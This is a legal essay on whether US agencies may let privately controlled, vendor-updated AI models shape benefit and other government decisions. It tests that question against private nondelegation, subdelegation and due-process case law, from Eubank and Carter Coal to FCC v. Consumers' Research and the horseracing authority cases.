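# Constitutional limits on handing governmental decisions to privately controlled AI

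## What does it mean for a government to rely on a vendor's AI?

Public agencies in the United States use software to process benefit claims, check travellers' faces at airports and sort incoming threats for FBI investigators. More and more of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that derive at least some of their decision rules from data instead of from a programmer. Private companies are involved in most of the federal systems in use. Often the company runs the system on its own computers and changes it on its own schedule. The company controls the model that produces the recommendation, although the agency keeps the legal power to decide and signs the letter to the claimant.

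American law has long restricted the transfer of public power to private parties, and four bodies of law are relevant here. The private nondelegation doctrine forbids the government to give a private party public power without supervising its use, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains. Statutory limits on subdelegation govern whether an agency may transfer a power that the legislature gave it. The constitutional right to procedural due process requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to contest its decision before it takes life, liberty or property. State constitutions add their own limits, which state courts interpret and which can be stricter than the federal ones.

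Courts that apply the private nondelegation doctrine require the private party to be subordinate to an agency that has "authority and surveillance" over it. How much authority and surveillance an agency has over a vendor's model depends partly on technical facts, starting with who made which choices about the model.

### Who builds the system, and who runs it

A legislature sets the conditions for a benefit, but a system that screens claims must also have a goal that can be measured. It could, for example, predict which claims examiners would have denied in the past, or which ones auditors would later find improper. A model built on past denials will reproduce the examiners' habits, including their errors.

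Machine-learning systems use data, usually a great deal of it, to infer a procedure for predicting some outcome, as *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, explains. The developer chooses which years and which claimants the training data covers, and which facts about each person the system considers. The choice of facts can go badly wrong. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* reports that an Arkansas home-care algorithm cut an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". Someone must also decide how strict the system should be, write any instructions it needs, and find computers to run it on.

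An agency could build and run its own AI, but it usually buys from a vendor. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four departments and agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services, in which the vendor keeps the program on its own or rented servers and the agency sends in cases and gets back answers. Sometimes an agency receives AI it did not ask for. When the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot. According to The Regulatory Review, commercial licence terms often leave the vendor in control of a product's design and training data.

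How much of such a system an agency can see depends on the system's type. The oldest decision software applies fixed rules written in code, such as rejecting a claim if income exceeds a certain figure. Anyone with access to the code can follow each step, and the same claim gets the same answer until somebody edits the program.

A statistical model produces a score instead. The developer's software works out from past cases how much weight each fact about a claimant should carry, and the model combines the weighted facts into a number *s* between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the claim is to fail the conditions. Someone then has to pick a threshold *t*. The system marks a claim for denial when *s* ≥ *t*, which gives

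denial rate = share of all claims with *s* ≥ *t*.

Lowering the threshold *t* from 0.80 to 0.75 changes the outcome from approval to denial for every claim that scored between those values. Changing the model's weights can have the same effect even if *t* stays the same, because the new weights change the scores.

Developers train large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text with no benefits programme in mind. The agency or its contractor then adapts the model with written instructions (the system prompt) and often adds a search step (retrieval) that supplies passages from the agency's manual along with the claimant's file. The model produces text, such as a summary, a recommendation or a draft letter, and the system need not use a score or threshold. How strict the system is depends on the wording of the instructions and how the model responds to it. Nobody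 can simply read this from the model's billions of numerical weights, so the agency has to test the system to find out.

### What a vendor update can change

A vendor update is a change that the vendor makes to a model, its data, thresholds or instructions after the government has adopted the model. The familiar example is retraining, in which the vendor adds newer cases to the data and recomputes the model's weights. If examiners were unusually strict last year, perhaps during a drive against fraud, the retrained model can apply the same strictness to this year's claimants.

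A vendor may also replace the base model, the general-purpose language model underneath its product, with a newer one. Even if the agency's instructions stay the same, the new model may apply a line such as "recommend denial if the medical evidence is insufficient" differently, and recommend denial in cases where the old one would not have. Moving a threshold also changes outcomes, as calculated above. Adding one instruction, such as counting a missing document against the claimant, can turn a request for more paperwork into a refusal. None of these changes requires a legislature to amend a statute or an agency to revise a regulation.

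The vendor of a language model can also change what a user gets without changing the model itself. It can alter the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, the retrieval step, or the routing that sends some requests to one model and some to another (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*).

Updating a model can change its output substantially. In an early test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 three months apart and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also change between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how successive versions of hosted models graded the same essays, and all five version changes it examined shifted how severely the models graded.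 Even within one company's line of models, one update could raise grades and another could lower them. Grading an essay is different from deciding a claim, but both apply a written standard to a written file, and a model that starts grading more severely looks much like a screener that starts denying more claims.

A provider can also change an AI system without changing its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the exercise a year later. By then the providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini distinguishes version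 drift, where the provider keeps the same model under the name but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The notice that providers promised ranged from none to six months, and in both cases where it was possible to check, they gave less than they had promised.

Some changes in a chatbot's answers last only days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gave chatbots the same items day after day. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. Answers from Mistral's chatbot shifted for the rest of the month after the company changed its chat interface.

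A government can guard against much of this by insisting on a version that stays unchanged until the government agrees to a new one. This is easiest when the government holds the model's weights and runs the model on its own machines. With a hosted model, it depends on what the vendor offers. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a particular version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. No provider published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. These findings rest on public documents and ordinary customer access; a government contract may secure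 more.

A fixed version can also become less reliable over time as the claims change, which GAO calls "model drift". An agency that refuses every update may end up with a worse system than one that accepts them.

### How much the federal government uses

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory, last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, 447, followed by NASA with 425 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 367. Some of the Veterans Affairs systems help process benefits (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, 2026). The Social Security Administration has 17 uses that support service delivery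 and benefits processing, about half its total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

The growth in reported uses is harder to measure than the total. GovExec put the increase over 2024 at 105% and Brookings put it at 69%, because they started from different 2024 totals. Some of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in reporting. Still, the upward trend is clear enough. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an earlier audit of 11 agencies, found that reported uses had already nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

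Most entries in the inventory are still plans or pilots. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational entries for which agencies disclosed the developer. That percentage is a rough guide, because agencies did not disclose the developer for most entries in the full inventory. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, reports 378 AI uses at Defense as of February.

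The 445 "high-impact" entries matter most to the people affected. OMB applies that label when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on, among other things, a person's civil rights or safety. Agencies apply this test to their own uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system that informs a human official is a principal basis for the official's decision. Agencies listed another 110 uses as presumptively high-impact but concluded that they did not qualify as high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called on the agency in September 2026 to classify its high-impact uses better. Brookings found that more than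 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every question that an agency may have to answer for the inventory, including questions about the vendor's name, the training data and whether affected people can appeal. None covers which version of a model is running, who may change it, or how many decisions it is used for in a year. This gap matters more here than any of those above, because it means nobody can work out from the official figures how many federal decisions depend on a model that a vendor is free to alter.

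### An invented benefits agency

In this invented example, a federal agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year using a model that a private vendor built, hosts and updates. The model marks 12,000 of the claims (12%) for denial, and the agency approves the rest. One official, who works 1,500 hours a year, reviews all the denials and has seven and a half minutes for each if the official does nothing else. The official has an override right, a legal power to depart from what the system recommends or decides.

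Then the vendor updates the model. The statute, the regulations and the mix of claims stay the same, but the model now marks 15% of claims for denial, or 15,000 a year, which is 3,000 more than before. The official still has 1,500 hours, so the time per denial falls to six minutes. The agency would need another 375 hours to spend as long on each denial as it did before.

The 3,000 is a net figure. If the update also cleared 2,000 claims that the old model would have marked, then 5,000 claimants who would have received the benefit under the old version now face denial. The official sees only denials, and so would not see the 2,000 cleared claims.

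The agency could require an official to accept each denial before it takes effect (prior approval), or let denials take effect at once and allow the official to reverse them afterwards (later review). Either way, the workload is 15,000 files at six minutes each. An official who signs the files without examining them is rubber-stamping.

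## Where does the rule against private delegation come from?

Long before computers, the Supreme Court heard cases about officials who could only approve what private parties had decided. The early cases were about land.

### Neighbours and building permits

An ordinance in Richmond, Virginia, let the owners of two-thirds of the property along one side of a block require the city's committee on streets to set a building line, which no new house could cross. The committee chose the distance, between 5 and 30 feet from the street. A landowner named Eubank already had a permit for a house when the neighbours asked for a line. The committee set it about 14 feet back. The house's bay window extended about three feet past the line, and the city fined Eubank $25.

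In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city ordinance deprived Eubank of property without due process of law, violating the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds states and their cities. If the owners of two-thirds of the property on a block asked for a building line, a city committee had to set one and could choose only where it went. The ordinance gave the owners no standard to follow, so they could act "solely for their own interest or even capriciously". The Court pointed out that one person who owned two-thirds of a block could control the land of several others who owned the rest.

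Five years later, in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that looks similar. It banned billboards on blocks where half the buildings were homes, unless the owners of most of the frontage consented in writing. The Court relied on evidence that rubbish gathered around billboards and caught fire, and that criminals hid behind them. The city could therefore have banned billboards outright, so advertisers lost nothing when the neighbours got the power to allow them. In Richmond, by contrast, the neighbours had imposed a restriction that would not otherwise have existed, and the committee was a "mere automatic register" of their wishes. Justice Joseph McKenna, who wrote the *Eubank* opinion, dissented without giving reasons.

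In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Company v. Roberge* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Seattle even though the city's rule let neighbours lift a ban rather than impose one. The city allowed homes for old people in its most restricted residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented. A trustee that housed about 14 poor old people wanted to put up a new building for 30, and the building superintendent refused a permit solely because the consents were missing. The trustee won the permit. The justices reasoned that the city, by allowing such homes at all, had already found them consistent with the public interest, and that nobody had shown this one would harm the district as billboards might. The consent rule therefore worked as a veto, which the owners of little more than a third of the land could use by doing nothing. They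 had no standard to apply and no official duty to anyone, and their refusal was final.

The Court decided all three cases on due process. The separation of powers, which divides federal power among Congress, the President and the courts, played no part because the power in question belonged to cities.

### Trade codes, coal and tobacco

The best-known federal cases date from the New Deal, when Congress asked industries to help write their own rules. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, trade groups could propose "codes of fair competition" for the President to approve. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court said that giving legislative power to trade associations "is unknown to our law". Judges have cited that passage ever since as a ban on private delegation.

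*The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Volokh, 2023) argues that the Court struck down the President's own power over the codes, because Congress had given too little guidance on how to use it, and did not establish a rule against private delegation. A trade group's code had no force until the President approved it, and the President could add exceptions, reject it or write a different one. This reading seems right, and it means the famous passage was not part of the holding.

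A year later the Court did strike down a power that private parties held themselves. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 put a 15% tax on coal sales and gave back nine-tenths of it to producers who accepted a federal code. The Carter Coal Company's directors believed the Act was unconstitutional but decided to accept the code because the full tax might have bankrupted the company, and a shareholder sued to stop them. Under the code, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, every producer who had accepted the code had to observe those hours. Similar agreements set minimum wages district by district.

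In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court called giving private persons power over miners' hours and wages "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It reasoned that an official is "presumptively disinterested", while these private persons might have interests that conflicted with those of others in the same business. The Court relied on the Fifth Amendment, which applies the due process requirement to the federal government, and cited *Eubank* and *Roberge*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed that the delegation was invalid, but his first objection was that Congress had set no standards for the hours and wages. The decision also rested on the Court's holding, earlier in the same opinion, that miners' wages and hours were local matters outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.

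Private parties could still have a say in whether a regulation took effect. Under the Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935, the Secretary of Agriculture wrote standards for tobacco and could make inspection compulsory at a chosen market only if two-thirds of the growers had voted for it. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). A minority of growers could be bound by rules they had voted against, much as a minority of coal producers had been. But the growers wrote none of the rules, and a vote in favour allowed the Secretary to act but did not require it, whereas the neighbours' request in Richmond had obliged the committee to act.

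Congress had meanwhile passed a new coal statute, under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission. The commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify" the proposals, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The subordination test comes from *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority and surveillance.

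The producers of 1940 had as much to gain from high prices as those of 1936 had from low wages, but a public commission now decided whether their proposals became law. The cases also differ in the power at issue. In 1936 the Court condemned private control over wages and hours, and it struck down that Act's price provisions only because it thought Congress would not have passed them separately. It therefore never judged the same power both with and without a commission in charge.

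### When is a company part of the government?

The rule against private delegation does not apply to a body that is really part of the government, but it is not always obvious which bodies are. Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as a corporation. A 2008 statute had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. Freight trains share track with passenger trains, so the standards affected the freight railways, and their association sued.

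In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Amtrak was private and that Congress could not give regulatory authority to a private company, however clear the accompanying guidance. The Supreme Court disagreed about Amtrak's status in 2015. It had already held in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995) that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it by statute, had done so to pursue governmental objectives, and had kept for the government permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. In 2015 the Court also considered how closely the government directed Amtrak in practice, including its day-to-day operations, budget and transparency rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have since weighed these wider factors along with the three from *Lebron*. Courts can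 treat a body as part of the government even if a statute says it is not a government agency.

An ordinary AI vendor is private under either approach because Congress did not create it and the government does not choose its directors. It would be private even if all its customers were public agencies.

When the case went back to the D.C. Circuit, Judge Janice Rogers Brown held in 2016 that the scheme violated due process even though Amtrak was a government body. The statute required Amtrak to maximise profits, but also let it help write rules that affected the freight railways it competed with for scarce track. The same kind of self-interest that had invalidated the coal producers' power was enough to invalidate Amtrak's.

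Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas had written separately in the 2015 case that private parties can never hold federal regulatory power, because the Constitution gives federal power to three branches and private parties are in none of them. Their objection is much broader than the one in *Carter Coal* because it applies whether or not the private party has anything to gain.

### One doctrine or several?

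Volokh thinks that judges and scholars use one name for three different objections. One is that Congress may not give away its legislative power. A statute that delegates power must therefore contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it, and if it does not, Congress has to narrow the grant. Volokh finds no stricter version of this test for private recipients, and counts at least four cases in which the Supreme Court upheld private delegations against this objection. In one of them, from 1908, a statute let the American Railway Association choose the standard height of the draw bars that couple freight cars, and a federal commission then had to adopt that height as law.

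Private delegation may also violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires people who exercise significant federal authority in a continuing position to be properly appointed, usually by the President with the Senate's consent. A private person can be appointed, but Volokh thinks a corporation cannot, because its shareholders could later replace the people running it with others who had not been properly appointed.

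The last objection is to how the decision-maker applies the power. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a mayor who also sat as a judge received part of the fines from people he convicted. That violated due process even though he was a public official, and Volokh puts *Carter Coal* in the same category. The remedy is to change how the decision-maker is paid or, in most cases, to have someone neutral decide.

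The classification matters because due process binds states and cities as well as the federal government, while the other two objections apply only to federal power. It also affects what an agency can fix. An agency can often correct unfair procedures by adopting better ones, but if Congress granted it too much power, promising to use that power modestly does not solve the problem.

The legal scholar Paul Larkin does not accept this sorting. He treats the neighbour cases, *Schechter* and *Carter Coal* as a single private nondelegation doctrine. He explains *Currin* as a case about a power to halt regulation, which he considers less dangerous than a power to impose it. Volokh replies that this distinction does not explain the draw-bar case. Volokh is right, because the association's choice became a binding rule for the railways.

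Volokh's claim that private status makes no difference is less convincing. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in a federal telephone subsidy after asking whether the company was subordinate to the agency. The intelligible-principle test does not include that question, so courts are applying a distinct test to private parties, whatever its proper constitutional source.

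Mishra (2015), in *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law*, proposes Article II of the Constitution as the source of the rule. Article II gives the executive power to the President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Mishra would first ask whether a private party's task involves that power and, if so, whether the party is a proper subordinate of the President. The President need not control every detail. Strong control of one kind can make up for weak control of another, provided the President remains accountable for how the law is carried out.

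Mishra's limit could also apply when the executive branch hands a task to a private party without instruction from Congress. This matters for AI because an agency typically gets a vendor's model by contract, and no statute names the vendor or gives it any power.

Kimberly Brown, a law professor (not the judge in the Amtrak case), argues in *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers* (2016) that the existing nondelegation doctrine covers what Congress delegates, but not work that an agency passes on to outsiders. Brown's example is the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on carbon emissions. Brown writes that two private lawyers and a scientist with industry ties wrote the first draft, rather than staff of the Environmental Protection Agency.

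The Congressional Research Service now describes the doctrine more broadly, saying it may apply whenever Congress, the President or an agency grants federal power to a private party. If that is correct, much of Brown's gap has closed. But the founding cases cannot establish this broader reading, because in each one a statute or city ordinance gave the private party its role, not an agency that had simply hired help.

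### A vendor with a stake and a vendor without one

Suppose the invented benefits agency can choose between two vendors. One charges a flat monthly fee. The other takes a percentage of what the agency saves on each denied claim.

Due process treats them very differently. The second vendor resembles the mayor in *Tumey*, because it earns more when its model denies more claims. A claimant would not have to prove that the vendor had biased the model because, as Volokh explains, courts ask whether the probability of bias is too high. A vendor's stake can also come from something other than its fee. If a government used an AI developer's model to help choose which AI companies received research grants, the developer would have influence over its own competitors, which is very close to *Carter Coal*.

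A neutral official who makes the real decision would usually cure the problem, but that cure has limits. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton et Fils S.A.* (1987), a court had appointed a company's lawyer to prosecute the company's opponent for disobeying a court order. The Supreme Court disapproved, even though the prosecution could not succeed unless a court agreed, because a prosecutor makes many choices that the court never supervises. A vendor that sets thresholds and selects training data also makes choices that the reviewing official never sees. A claimant's lawyer could draw that comparison, although no court in these cases did.

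The flat-fee vendor is much safer on this ground, but not completely safe. In *Eubank* and *Roberge*, the Court objected to caprice as well as selfishness, and the private parties had no standard to follow. If an agency asked a disinterested vendor to flag "weak" claims and let it decide what "weak" meant, a claimant could make the same complaint.

The fee makes little difference under the other theories. The intelligible-principle test depends on how tightly the statute confines the power, so a detailed benefits law would probably satisfy it with either vendor. The Appointments Clause analysis depends on whether the vendor exercises significant authority of its own. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has said that most contractors do not, because their work usually has no legal effect until an official acts on it. It would be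 much harder to say the same of a vendor whose model's denials took effect without an official's action.

Under Mishra's approach, the result would depend on the government's control over the work. A vendor paid a flat fee might fail the test if it could change the model without telling the agency, while a vendor paid for each denial might pass if officials controlled every version and every decision. For Justices Alito and Thomas, neither company could hold regulatory power, so the question would be whether running the model amounts to holding it.

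If Brown is right about the gap, the nondelegation doctrine would not apply to either contract, because the agency itself made both. The claimant who faced the flat-fee vendor would then lose the most promising constitutional argument, but the one who faced the other vendor could still rely on due process, against a state agency as well as a federal one.

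## How much supervision must a federal agency keep?

Brown complained that agencies hand work to outsiders on their own initiative. Courts can deal with some of these transfers without using the Constitution, by asking whether the statute that gave the agency its power lets the agency pass that power on.

### When an agency passes on its own power

The leading case, *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), is about access to telephone networks. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts. In 2003 the FCC handed much of that decision to state utility commissions, to be made market by market. The D.C. Circuit struck this arrangement down.

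The court presumed that an agency's leaders may delegate a decision to their own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise. They may delegate it to someone outside the agency only with positive evidence that Congress allowed it. This stricter rule covers other governments as well as companies, so it did not help the FCC that the state commissions were public bodies. The court reasoned that the public cannot easily tell whom to hold responsible when an outsider decides, and that an outsider may not share the agency's national outlook.

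The FCC had kept some control. It would take over if a state commission failed to act within nine months, and a company unhappy with a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling. But the FCC had not promised to answer, let alone by a particular date. The court accepted that an agency may use outsiders to gather facts or give advice, provided that the agency makes the final decision itself. The agency may not rubber-stamp outsiders' decisions and call them advice, and a vague claim to have the last word is not enough.

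This is a rule about reading statutes, so Congress can authorise the transfer. Until it does, a claimant at the hypothetical benefits agency has a fairly simple argument that if the statute says the agency shall determine who is eligible, the agency needs Congress's permission before it lets a vendor's model do so. The agency would reply that the model only advises.

### The telephone fund

The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is now the main authority on how much control the Constitution requires an agency to keep over work it gives to a private body. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 makes telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In 1997 the FCC had an association of carriers set up a private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative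 Company, which runs the fund from day to day. No statute expressly allowed the FCC to hand over this work.

The company also prepares the figures behind each carrier's bill. Every quarter,

contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenues,

and each carrier pays its own projected revenue multiplied by that factor. For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected $1 million in revenue owed $252,000. By March 2025 it was nearly 37%.

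The company sends its expense projections to the FCC at least 60 days before the quarter begins, and the revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, changes them if it sees a reason to, calculates the factor and publishes it. It then has 14 days to make further changes, after which the factor is "deemed approved" under the FCC's own regulations.

The non-profit Consumers' Research, a carrier and several consumers challenged the 2022 factor. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them on the unusual theory that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the two doctrines address different problems, legislating by agencies and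 governing by private bodies, so combining two claims that each fail does not establish a violation.

Kagan gave several reasons for finding the company subordinate to the FCC. The FCC appoints its board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must follow the FCC's rules and written instructions. Anyone it has wronged can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. To estimate revenue, the company only adds up numbers that the carriers supply. Estimating expenses takes much more work, but FCC rules already fix who is eligible, how to calculate each subsidy and, for some programmes, how much the fund may spend. If a rule is unclear or does not cover a situation, the company has to ask the FCC.

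A private body can do a good deal of forecasting for an agency if it must ask the agency whenever the rules don't cover a question. But if a vendor's AI model is given a file that the agency's manual doesn't cover, it will produce an answer anyway, unless somebody has designed the system to refer such files to an official.

The FCC's control over the board is weaker than it sounds because, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in dissent, the agency's regulations reserve a supermajority of seats for people from the industry and from groups that benefit from the subsidies. The majority relied more on its finding that the FCC alone had the authority to decide the contribution factor.

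The challengers read "deemed approved" to mean that the company's projections could become binding through the FCC's silence. Kagan replied that by the time the 14 days begin, the FCC has already reviewed the projections, set the factor and published it. The challengers also argued that the FCC's approval was a rubber stamp, because it so rarely changed the company's figures. The Court found it enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". It declined to count rejections, just as it had not asked in *Sunshine Anthracite* how often the coal commission turned down the producers' prices.

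Kagan added that a low rate of rejection can be hard to interpret. According to former FCC commissioners, the company shares its projections informally before it submits them, so the two sides may settle their disagreements before the formal submission. There may also be little to disagree about, because the task is so narrow. These explanations are plausible for this company, but the Court's stated rule does not depend on them. An agency that accepted every recommendation because nobody read them would also seem to satisfy the rule, as long as it approved the recommendations before they took effect.

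A court could still resist that result. The Court had already found that the company made no policy, so a judge reviewing a private body that did make policy could limit the passage on rubber-stamping to bodies that don't. I don't expect that argument to succeed often, because the passage is so categorical.

The dissenters took no position on this. Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC the power to tax. In a footnote, he listed questions that nobody had properly raised, including whether the statute allowed the FCC to pass its work to a private corporation at all. The D.C. Circuit's warning against rubber-stamping therefore still applies as a rule about statutes, even though the Constitution appears to tolerate rubber-stamping. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but, citing Volokh, doubted that a separate private nondelegation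 doctrine exists.

The decision also narrows the gap that Brown identified. Although Congress had not chosen the company, the Supreme Court tested its role under the private nondelegation doctrine and said that a regulation can violate the doctrine just as a statute can. It would be odd if an agency could avoid that test by using a contract instead of a regulation.

### Who writes the rules of horse racing

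In the telephone case, the agency acted before anyone had to pay. In the horseracing cases, a private body can act first.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Authority drafts the rules and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes them for comment. Under the original Act, the FTC had 60 days to decide and had to approve any rule consistent with the Act and with the rules it had already approved. It could not reject a rule just because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view.

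In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional on its face, meaning in all its applications. Within weeks, Congress responded by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Congress took that wording from the Maloney Act, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

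The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the amended Act in 2023. According to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, the court asked whether the agency "retains authority over the implementation of federal law". The Fifth Circuit came to agree about the rules but not about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Kyle Duncan (2026) explained that the original problem was that the FTC could not overrule the Authority on policy, not who wrote the first draft. The FTC now has that power.

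The horsemen's associations objected that a rule might bind them before the FTC changed it. Duncan answered that the FTC could adopt a rule postponing the effective date, and that if the delay caused harm, someone could bring an as-applied challenge, which contests the law only as it applies in a particular case. The associations also feared that the Authority would govern through informal guidance letters. The Authority conceded that such letters have no legal force, and the FTC can review them.

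The FTC's power to change the rules was enough, whether or not it had ever used that power. Similarly, the FCC's power to revise the projections was enough, however rarely it did so.

Texas, which had joined the case, pointed out that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, whereas the FCC does both for its company. Duncan accepted this but gave more weight to the FTC's final say over the rules. His concession about the budget looks mistaken. Daily Racing Form's *FTC approves 2026 HISA budget* (2026) reports that the FTC approved the Authority's $78.4 million spending plan by two votes to none. The vote came three and a half months into the budget year, which suggests that an agency may exercise such a power loosely.

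Two other challenges to the Act failed. The horsemen argued that members of the industry were regulating their competitors, as in *Carter Coal*. But the Act bars people with various financial ties to racing from the board and from independent committee seats, and the trial court found no proof of adverse interests. A Texas racing company argued that the Authority's directors had to be appointed as federal officers. The court applied the *Lebron* test and found the Authority private, because it was incorporated under Delaware law shortly before the Act passed and the government appoints none of its directors. An AI vendor would probably defeat an Appointments Clause claim in the Fifth Circuit for the same reason, but would then have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine.

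### Who enforces the rules

The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, fine people, suspend them from racing and sue them in federal court. For doping and medication, it contracts most of this work to another private organisation. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

A person who receives a penalty can ask an administrative law judge at the FTC to review the case afresh, and can then petition the FTC's commissioners, but the FTC does not approve penalties in advance. TrueNicks' *Sixth Circuit Again Holds HISA Constitutional* reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act for a second time on 17 December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court regarded internal enforcement as a permissible use of the Act because every sanction is subject to FTC oversight. On 11 June 2026, however, the Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions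 unconstitutional on their face.

Duncan objected that later review leaves out most of enforcement. By the time an FTC judge sees a case, the Authority may have questioned a person, searched a barn, brought a charge and decided it. He compared this to a city that let private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets while the police department reviewed the fines, and said everyone would agree that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

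The Sixth Circuit can point to *Consumers' Research*, where fresh review by the FCC was one of the signs that the company was subordinate. Duncan replied that the company's projections had no effect until the FCC acted, and his is the better reading of the case. Kagan mentioned fresh review when she described the general relationship between the FCC and the company, but she called the FCC's sole authority over the contribution factor critical. Duncan slightly overstated the contrast when he summarised the company's work as "just doing arithmetic", because Kagan used that phrase only for the revenue figures, not for the harder job of estimating expenses.

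The timing matters more because a fine or ban applies from the Authority's decision, even during an appeal, unless the administrative law judge or the FTC grants a stay. One veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance, bought long before the ban, in a trailer. The Authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month suspension. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty and the commissioners declined to review it.

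Later review also does nothing unless somebody asks for it. In another case, the Authority's investigators searched a woman's barn and her mother's car, and the Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her for 48 months. She appealed but then settled, and the FTC's judge dismissed the case without deciding it. Duncan expected settlements to be common, and in each one only the private body would have applied the law. Much the same would happen at the invented benefits agency if the model's denials took effect at once and many claimants never appealed.

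The Authority's power to sue is the hardest part of the Act to defend. The Authority may ask a federal court to order someone to stop breaking the rules, and the Act gives the FTC no part in the decision to sue, before or after. A judge still decides whether to grant the order, but the Fifth Circuit treated choosing whom to sue as itself an executive power. The court contrasted this power with the False Claims Act, which it had upheld in 2001. That Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, but the government can take over the case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed.

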